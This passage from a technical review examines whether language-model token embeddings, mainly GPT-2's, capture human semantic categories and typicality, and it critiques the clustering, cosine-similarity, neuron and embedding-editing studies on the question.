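I(X;C) is the information needed to identify an item's group, and β sets how much distance counts. If each of the 552 items forms its own group, the distance is zero, but I(X;C) is log₂ 552, or 9.1 bits. If all the items form one group, I(X;C) is zero, but the distance is as large as the spread of the whole list. A good grouping balances the two to keep their weighted total low.

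The models' clusters had lower (better) scores on the compression measure than the human categories at most of the cluster counts tested, and clusters from embedding tables had lower scores than those from later layers. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend toward statistical compactness, while people keep distinctions that are useful for other purposes.

The comparison favours the clusters. Human category lists don't come with vectors, so the distances within a human category have to be measured in some embedding space. K-means forms groups with small distances in that space, whereas Rosch's students made their judgments without it, so almost any human grouping would score worse. The models' results on this comparison also had no clear relation to their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (a correlation of −0.20 across 13 models, p = 0.51).

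### When categories appear in training

Shani and colleagues also followed the training of OLMo-7B, using 57 saved copies of the model. The match with human categories rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Scores varied from one copy to the next, but the trend was clear. The best match was in layer 28 early in training and in layers nearer the middle later.

These scores come from contextual representations in the model's layers, so they don't show when categories appear in the embedding table. The fast start is consistent with the evidence that simple word statistics dominate early training. Repeating the test on the embedding tables of the same 57 copies would be easy and would show whether categories form there before they form in the layers.

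### Typical and untypical members

Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as " robin" and " bird", and correlated it with people's ratings of how typical the item is. The correlation is 1 if the items are in the same order on both measures, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
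|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | −0.032 | 0.063 | −0.017 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.005 | 0.038 | −0.029 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.144 | 0.107 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.280 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| BERT-large | 0.378 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| GloVe | 0.315 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Word2vec | 0.442 | 0.349 | 0.437 |
| GPT-2 small, best layer | −0.046 | 0.118 | 0.010 |
| GPT-2 medium, best layer | 0.077 | 0.109 | −0.029 |

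All rows except the last two are for token embeddings or word vectors. There is no embedding-table result for GPT-2 small. On the 1975 list, 22 of the 25 decoder-only models scored below 0.15.

The paper's caption says that higher human scores mean less typical items, so a positive correlation would mean disagreement. Word2vec would then be one of the worst systems, so the caption is probably out of date and positive values probably mean agreement. The caption also mentions the cosine with a group's centre instead of the category's name, so it isn't entirely certain which one the table reports.

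The layer that separates categories best differs from the one that best captures typicality. BERT-large's typicality correlation on the 1973 list fell from 0.378 in the embedding table to −0.120 at its best layer for categories. A model can therefore group robins and penguins together without placing the robin nearer than the penguin to " bird".

### Why the typicality scores are so low

Shani and colleagues think the low correlations show that models capture the boundaries of categories but not their inner structure. For GPT-2, the low correlations could instead result from the test itself, for at least three reasons.

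A category's name is used differently from the names of its members. People write "a chair" and "two chairs", but "a piece of furniture". The tokens " furniture" and " chair" therefore follow partly different words, which keeps their embeddings apart however typical chairs are. "Clothing" has the same problem. A fairer measure of typicality would be an item's average cosine with the other members of its category. This is also closer to Rosch's explanation that typical members share more features with the rest of the category.

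The test also seems to compute a single correlation across all the categories in a list. In the 1975 results, a correlation of 0.086 counts as significant and 0.079 doesn't, as we'd expect from one correlation over about 550 items. Pooling the categories this way can hide typicality. If every bird had a higher cosine with " bird" than any piece of furniture had with " furniture", and the cosine ranges of the other eight categories were just as separate, the correlation over all ten would be only about 0.1, even with the items in each category in perfect order of typicality. Real categories overlap more than this, and word2vec reached 0.349 on the same list, so pooling doesn't always hide typicality. Computing the correlation within each category and then averaging would avoid the problem.

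Word splitting is the third reason. GPT-2 splits the items into 2.3 tokens on average. If a word's vector is the average of k pieces, and the cosine between any two tokens involved is c, its cosine with the category's name is

c / √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k)

With GPT-2 small's average of c = 0.27, a word with no special connection to the category gets a cosine of 0.27 if it has one token, 0.34 if it has two and 0.38 if it has three. Untypical items are often rare words, which GPT-2 splits into more tokens, so they would get higher cosines for this reason alone. This pushes the correlation below zero. Centring would remove most of this effect, as with pairs of split words.

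Shani and colleagues reply that the models' vocabularies overlap substantially, so tokenization alone can't explain why some models score higher than others. But two vocabularies can share most of their common words and still tokenize "nightingale" differently. The reply also doesn't address a problem that lowers many models' scores at once.

The results suggest that splitting words lowers the scores. Word2vec and GloVe, which store one vector for each whole word, have the highest scores on the 1975 and 1978 lists. RoBERTa splits words much as GPT-2 does but is otherwise similar to BERT, and its typicality scores are as close to zero as GPT-2 medium's. However, the first Gemma 2B has a much larger vocabulary and should split fewer words, yet it scored only 0.069, 0.078 and 0.007.

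Ambiguous words are another possible cause, but Shani and colleagues consider it unlikely because most of the items are concrete nouns, which tend to have few meanings. The 943 words have a median of two meanings in WordNet and an average of 3.47. At least half the words therefore have more than one meaning, and WordNet's count doesn't show which meaning is common in ordinary text. But ambiguity probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-2 and BERT, because the lower-case BERT scored much better than GPT-2 even though it can't distinguish a robin from someone called Robin.

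GPT-2 medium's score near zero is therefore weak evidence that its embedding table has no graded structure. A better test would use only single-token items, centre the embeddings, and measure each item's similarity to the other members of its category, analysing each category separately. It would also control for word frequency, because typical members tend to be common words and a positive result could otherwise reflect frequency rather than typicality.

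### Similarity judgments and a German GPT-2

Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, compared embeddings with people's judgments without using categories. They showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Picking "figure" from "body", "face" and "figure" counts as evidence that "body" and "face" are similar. The 40 nouns form 9,880 triplets, and each participant judged 247. The researchers used the answers to calculate a similarity for each of the 780 noun pairs, then correlated these similarities with cosines from five sets of vectors. For BERT and GPT-2, they used the embeddings before adding position vectors or applying any layers.

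| German vectors | Correlation with people's judgments | Correlation with rated concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The order is much the same as in the typicality test, with word vectors first, then BERT, then GPT-2. The second column shows whether words that people rated as similarly concrete also had similar vectors. GPT-2's 0.06 was not significant, but its cosines were weakly related to word length (0.08). Splitting words into tokens could explain the relation to length, because Iaia and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's tokens, and longer words usually have more of them.

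Iaia and colleagues took all 40 nouns from a single cluster of fastText vectors to keep them similar in meaning. This makes the study a hard test for any model, because its vectors have to reproduce fine differences within one group. Choosing the words with fastText may also have affected fastText's own score. The p-values are less convincing than they look, because 780 pairs made from 40 words aren't independent, just as the 66 pairs of months aren't. The paper's link for the German GPT-2 leads to a BERT model from the same library, presumably by mistake.

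These results don't mean that GPT-2's design prevents a good match with human ratings, since Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's GPT-2-style models matched them much better when trained with Coupled Adam. Iaia and colleagues used raw cosines, so their study doesn't show how much centring would have helped.

### Typicality in the model's predictions

Another way to test typicality is to measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence such as "a robin is a bird". This avoids comparing embeddings, and the model processes a word split into several tokens as it normally would. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tried this on a range of models and found positive but modest correlations with human ratings. The models distinguished typical from atypical items less sharply than people did. Larger models matched the ratings better.

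In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a new fact about an item and measured how readily the models extended it to the whole category. People generalise to all birds more readily from robins than from penguins. The correlations were again positive and modest, but this time larger models did no better.

*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) repeated the first experiment with Rosch's 1975 ratings, using a population of variants of each model instead of a single copy. The original models' overall correlations were overestimates. In every model, the correlation depended strongly on the category. Models that predict the next token did best on different categories than models that fill in hidden words. A single figure for all ten categories can therefore hide large differences between them, whether it is calculated from sentence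 probabilities or from cosines.

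## Whether the model uses the categories that the clusters suggest

A similarity gap for the months shows how the embedding table is arranged, but not whether GPT-2 treats the months as a group when it predicts text, because the model never computes the cosine between two rows of the table.

### What happens to an embedding

Before the first layer uses the embedding of " June", the program adds a position vector to it and applies LayerNorm. LayerNorm takes the 768 numbers of one vector, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each column by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The layer multiplies the result by further learned matrices. For example, to work out how much one position should take in from another, it computes

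(Qx) · (Kz) = xᵀ QᵀK z

where x and z are the two normalised vectors and Q and K are learned matrices. If QᵀK left every vector unchanged, this would be an ordinary dot product. After training, it may ignore some directions and enlarge others.

A high cosine between two token embeddings doesn't guarantee that the model treats the tokens similarly. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but any part of a layer that uses only the second number gets 1 from the first vector and −1 from the second. Only nearly identical embeddings are sure to have nearly the same effect.

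The scoring step uses the embeddings more directly. GPT-2 multiplies the final vector h with the rows of the embedding table, with no matrix in between, so the scores of tokens i and j differ by h · (eᵢ − eⱼ). This difference can't exceed the length of h times the distance between the two embeddings. For embeddings of length 4, that distance is 4.8 at a cosine of 0.27 and 3.6 at 0.60, so the higher cosine lowers the maximum difference in score by about a quarter.

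### Rescaling the columns

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that two linear recommender systems can make identical predictions and still have different cosine similarities between their embeddings. These systems score an item for a user by the dot product of two learned vectors.

Suppose two items have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a user has the vector (1, 2). The scores are 5 and 1. If we divide the first number of every item by 3 and multiply the first number of every user by 3, the items become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the user becomes (3, 2). The scores are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the items drops from 0.8 to 0.

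The way training penalises large numbers determines whether it fixes the scale of each column. Steck and colleagues found that separate penalties on the two tables give unique cosines, but a penalty on the product of the tables leaves the scales open. With the product penalty and as many dimensions as items, one permitted choice of scales makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different patterns of item similarity. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they tested only linear ones.

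In a GPT-2-style model with separate input and output tables, the argument applies exactly to the output table. The model applies a final LayerNorm just before scoring, so we could divide one column of the output table by 3 and multiply the matching LayerNorm factor and constant by 3, and every score would stay the same.

GPT-2's tied table doesn't allow this, because the rescaled rows would also enter the first layer. LayerNorm would then compute a different average and standard deviation for each token, and no fixed change to the layer's weights could undo that for every token.

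As with centring, though, we can add the same vector to all of GPT-2's token embeddings without changing its predictions, if we subtract that vector from every position vector. As the added vector gets longer, the raw cosines all approach 1, while the centred cosines don't change. The objection is therefore much stronger against raw cosines in GPT-2 than against centred ones.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies to Steck and colleagues that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors must have length 1. This doesn't help with GPT-2, which learned its embeddings without that constraint. Scaling them to length 1 afterwards doesn't undo the effect of the column scales, since (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8.

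Steck and colleagues' own suggestions include comparing items by the model's outputs. For GPT-2, a researcher could record the scores of " June" and " October" in thousands of contexts, subtract each context's average score over the vocabulary, and correlate the two lists. In terms of the centred embeddings rᵢ and rⱼ, the correlation is

rᵢᵀ Σ rⱼ / √((rᵢᵀ Σ rᵢ)(rⱼᵀ Σ rⱼ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the final vectors. This is a cosine that weights each direction by how much the final vectors vary along it, so directions that never affect the scores count for nothing. Its drawback is that the result depends on the choice of texts.

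### Categories as directions

A category can also be easy to identify when its members have a low average cosine. Suppose we centre the embeddings and scale them to length 1, and that components along some direction a average 0.3 for 30 animals and zero for other tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. If the animals have nothing else in common, the cosine between two of them averages 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Suppose also that cosines between unrelated tokens average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

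About 1,800 unrelated tokens would then have a cosine above 0.09 with " dog", and probably few of its nearest neighbours would be animals. But selecting every token with a component above 0.2 along the direction a would give nearly all the animals and only about two other tokens.

The scoring step could use such a direction. A typical embedding in GPT-2 small is 3.39 from the average, so before scaling, an animal's component along *a* is about 1. If the final vector moves 3 units along *a*, the scores of all the animals rise by about 3, which makes their probabilities about 20 times as large relative to tokens with no component along *a*.

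*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) breaks down the cosine in a similar way. It uses independent component analysis to find axes on which most words have values near zero and a few have large ones. The cosine between two transformed vectors is a sum with one term per axis, and each term measures the meaning that the two words share along that axis. A pair of words can have one large term and still have a low cosine.

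The simplest estimate of the direction for animals is the average embedding of some known animals minus the average embedding of comparable other words. This estimate has to be tested on animals that weren't used to make it. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 769 tokens into any two groups, so perfectly separating 30 animals from 700 other words isn't evidence of an animal category if the classifier was fitted to those same words.

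In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park, Choe and colleagues represent properties such as "is an animal" as vectors. Earlier work had mostly used pairs of opposites, such as male and female, but "animal" has no natural opposite. In this representation, a set of categories such as mammals, birds and fish forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a corner for each category. They estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in two more recent models, Gemma and LLaMA-3. As *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* notes, the method uses the output embeddings and works only for concepts that are single tokens.

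Park and colleagues also proved that the hierarchy of concepts is related to the geometry of their vectors, with right angles between levels. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't.

Simple averages show how this can happen. Suppose 40 unrelated vectors of length 1 are called a "category" and any 10 of them a "subcategory". The category's average has a dot product of 1/40 both with itself and with the subcategory's average. The difference between the two averages is therefore at right angles to the category's average, even though the groups are arbitrary. The averages of any four groups also form the corners of a tetrahedron, unless they lie in a single plane.

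This doesn't rule out a real hierarchy. Nava and Wyart derived a different pattern from word co-occurrence, in which the strongest directions of variation separate the broad branches of a WordNet tree and weaker ones the finer branches. They found this pattern in word2vec and language models, and concluded that the hierarchy is robust but needn't involve exact right angles. There is better evidence for a category direction if it picks out new members of the category and random groups of words don't give equally good results.

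A direction that passes this test shows only that the information is present. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* distinguishes recovering or steering a category from the harder causal test of checking whether an edit fits the broader hierarchy. For example, an edit that makes a model treat an invented word as a bird should also make the model treat that word as an animal.

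### Neurons and the tokens that activate them

Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of neurons. A neuron takes the dot product of its input vector and a learned weight vector, adds a constant, and applies a function that maps most negative values to nearly zero. If GPT-2 used the clusters directly, the tokens that activate a neuron most might come from one cluster.

Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology of AI*, examined all 6,400 neurons in each of the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, using activations that OpenAI researchers had published. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation and sorted them by that average. They then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of neighboring tokens in the list.

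| Cosines between tokens next to each other in the list | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Middle half of the pairs | 0.27 to 0.48 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| Average for pairs with equal activation (to two decimals) | 0.375 | 0.406 |

Pichat and colleagues call these averages low on a scale from 0 to 1, and conclude that tokens with similar activation don't necessarily have similar embeddings. They tested whether most neurons average below 0.5, but didn't compare their results with random pairs of tokens.

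Without that baseline, we can't tell whether 0.38 is low. Random token pairs average 0.27 in GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 XL had the same average and spread, 0.38 would be two standard deviations above it, so a neuron's top tokens would be clearly more alike than random ones. Judging by the layer-by-layer measurements, the average is probably lower in XL, which would make the difference larger. The averages that Pichat and colleagues present as evidence against similarity could therefore support it.

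Spelling variants may account for part of the similarity. The top tokens of one neuron in the second layer include "vanilla" and "Vanilla", "tobacco" and "Tobacco", and "rye" and "Rye".

The narrower claim, that equal activation doesn't imply similar embeddings, is well supported. Pairs with equal activation were no more alike than other neighbours in the list. But we'd expect this from geometry, because a neuron's activation is a single number, and fixing it leaves a 1,600-dimensional vector free to vary in nearly all directions. As with the animals in the example above, 100 tokens could all activate a neuron and still have low cosine similarity with one another.

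The neuron with "vanilla" among its top tokens also responds to "whiskey", "nicotine", "Croatia", "Denmark" and "Finland". At one activation level, "vanilla" was next to "Switzerland". Pichat and colleagues suggest that such a neuron combines several smaller categories. Food and drink could then form one cluster in the embedding table and countries another, with a single neuron responding to both. Its top tokens could therefore have a low average cosine similarity even if each cluster were tight.

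A month later, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) returned to the same data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* and found that the cosines rise with activation. Cosines near the top of the lists reached about 0.48 in the first layer and 0.55 in the second. The rank correlation between activation and cosine was positive for 74% of neurons in the first layer and 81% in the second, but it averaged only 0.10 and 0.13. This qualifies the first paper's findings, because the tokens a neuron responds to most strongly are more alike than those further down its list, though spelling variants could again contribute.

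A better way to learn whether GPT-2 uses a particular category would be to start from the category rather than from the neurons. For example, a researcher could split a list of animals in half, look for neurons that respond more to the first half than to matched non-animal words, and then check whether the same neurons respond to the second half. The published activations would be enough for this test.

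### Editing a cluster of names

Changing the embeddings and observing what the model does gives more direct evidence. Khatir and colleagues did this for Indian and Pakistani names in versions of ALBERT and T5. They combined the names' communities into one group and computed the mean and standard deviation of its embeddings. They replaced each name's embedding with a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and 0.7 times the standard deviation. The new embeddings stayed in the same region but lost most of what had distinguished the names from one another.

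They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. They also fine-tuned the models to label parts of speech, to check whether the models still treated a name such as "Sharma" as a proper noun.

| Model | Fairness before | Fairness after | Part-of-speech accuracy before | Part-of-speech accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
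| ALBERT-xxl | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| T5-3B | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| T5-11B | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Khatir and colleagues describe this as reducing bias by 44% to 52%. However, the two fairness scores add up to exactly 1.00 for every model. Separate measurements would be unlikely to do that for all four models, so the scores are probably the shares of comparisons that each version won. In that case, the edited models were usually less biased, but we don't know by how much.

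The experiment shows that these models depend on the embeddings of the names, as would any model that receives words only through embeddings, but not that they use the cluster as a unit. Khatir and colleagues report no control edit on another group of tokens, and random changes to any set of names might weaken their associations. The part-of-speech results are also weak evidence that the names kept their role, because the models had five passes of further training to adjust and South Asian names probably make up only a small part of the test text.

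A stronger test would move the names' embeddings to the centre of a different cluster, such as cities, without further training. If the model then treated "Sharma" as a city, that would show that it uses the cluster's position. If it treated "Sharma" as neither a name nor a city, the edit would only have damaged the input.

### Training without semantic input vectors

If a model can learn equally well when its input embeddings can't form semantic groups, it doesn't need such groups. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested this by drawing each token in a fixed font, resizing the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and converting the pixels into an embedding vector of length 1. These embeddings stayed frozen while the rest of a GPT-2-like model learned from about 9 billion tokens. They group tokens by features such as token length, and the similar meanings of " dog" and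 " cat" don't bring their embeddings closer together.

With the pictures as fixed input vectors, the training loss of a 0.5-billion-parameter model followed nearly the same curve as that of a matching model with ordinary, trainable embeddings. When Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black-and-white noise, a smaller model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The layers can therefore learn how words are related even if the input vectors don't contain that information.

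The near-identical loss curves are Bochkov's useful result. The scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU don't support the further claim that frozen embeddings improve reasoning. The larger frozen model scored 22.29 and its trainable counterpart 11.37, but each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25. Neither model showed any knowledge of the subjects, and a score of 11 suggests that the model often failed to produce a valid answer. Two other models with frozen picture vectors, which used the vocabulary of Mistral Nemo, scored between about 4 and 16 on the subjects that Bochkov lists.

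Shravan's training comparison in *Kronecker Embeddings* is closer to GPT-2. Shravan trained the 124-million-parameter model mentioned earlier three times with an ordinary embedding table and three times with a new kind of input vector. In the new version, a fixed code of 256 × 16 = 4,096 numbers records which byte is at each of a token's first 16 positions, and a single learned matrix turns these into 768 numbers. The vector for " dog" is therefore a scaled sum of learned vectors for "a space in the first position", "d in the second position" and so on. Training can't move " dog" towards " cat" without also moving every other token that has one of those letters in the same position.

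The model with byte-based vectors reached an average validation loss of 3.295, compared with 3.378 for the ordinary one. This is 2.5% lower, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token was about 9% higher. The byte-based version had the lower loss at every reported checkpoint in all three runs.

The improvement may have little to do with bytes. The ordinary model had a tied table, while the new version had a separate output table and 3.1 million more parameters. Lopardo and colleagues' results suggest that a tied table works better for output than for input, so a separate output table might have helped by itself. Shravan acknowledges that the comparison lacks an ordinary model with two tables. Still, a model of GPT-2's size doesn't need a freely learned input table to predict text well.

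Both experiments removed semantic groups only from the input embeddings. The groups could still form in Shravan's output table, and Bochkov describes freezing only the input vectors. Bochkov's conclusion that meaning is not a property of the embedding matrix is therefore too broad, especially for GPT-2, which uses the same table to embed input tokens and to score the next token.

The experiments also don't show that GPT-2 ignores its clusters. A model that never had semantic input vectors learns to do without them, but a model that has them may still use them. To find out whether a trained model uses its clusters, a researcher has to change them after training, without letting the model adapt.

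Two of Shravan's smaller tests bear more directly on whether the model uses these groups. One followed tokens' nearest neighbours through the first two layers of an ordinary model. In the embedding table, 28% of the ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same word family, such as "nation" and "national". After the second layer, only 16% did, and the neighbours of "nation" included "gamer", "fullback" and "Blackhawks". In the byte-based model, the share hardly changed (22% and 23%). Groups in the embedding table can therefore fade within two layers, at least in one small model. But a layer may use a similarity and then overwrite it, so fading isn't evidence that the groups went unused.

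The other test added a typing error to 110 short prompts. The byte-based model kept its top prediction in 61 cases and the ordinary model in 52. The difference is nine prompts, from one run of each model. If it is real, it suggests that layers treat inputs with similar vectors alike, in this case words with similar spellings.

### Embeddings as a store of word meanings

Grindrod and Grindrod take a position opposed to Bochkov's. They ask whether a language model has a lexical store, in which each word has an entry with information about its meaning. The alternative is what the philosopher François Recanati calls "meaning eliminativism", the view that words need no fixed meanings because meaning arises each time someone uses them. If this were true of a language model, its embeddings would be placeholders, perhaps with some information about grammar, and its layers would supply the meaning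 from context.

Grindrod and Grindrod argue that their clusters rule out the possibility that RoBERTa's embeddings are mere placeholders, and conclude that language models still require a lexical store. The clusters are good evidence for the first claim, but "require" is too strong, since Bochkov's and Shravan's models learned to predict text without semantic input vectors. Grindrod and Grindrod also didn't test whether RoBERTa uses the information they found.

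There is good theoretical reason to think that trained models use the similarities between embeddings. Training adjusts embeddings to reduce the loss. An input embedding can affect the loss only through the layers that process it, so similarities learned this way must have affected predictions at some point in training, apart from side effects such as the drift of rare tokens. But GPT-2 uses the same table to represent the tokens it reads and to score the tokens it might predict. Some similarities may therefore come mainly from the output side, where they help the model raise or lower the scores of several tokens at once.

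Grindrod and Grindrod also point out that some of the information isn't strictly about meaning. One of their clusters contains " Trump", " Obama" and " Putin". Their being politicians is arguably a fact about the world rather than part of what their names mean. An entry in such a store would be closer to an encyclopedia article than a dictionary definition.

To test whether GPT-2 uses the similarity among months, a researcher could copy the embedding table so that the input and output sides can be edited separately, estimate the direction that distinguishes months from matched words, and remove it from the months' input rows. If GPT-2 uses this direction when it processes a month, the edit should worsen its predictions of the following words more than an equally large change to the same rows in a random direction does. Removing the direction from the output rows instead would show whether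 GPT-2 relies on it to predict a month after "born in". Neither edit involves retraining, so the model couldn't learn to compensate.
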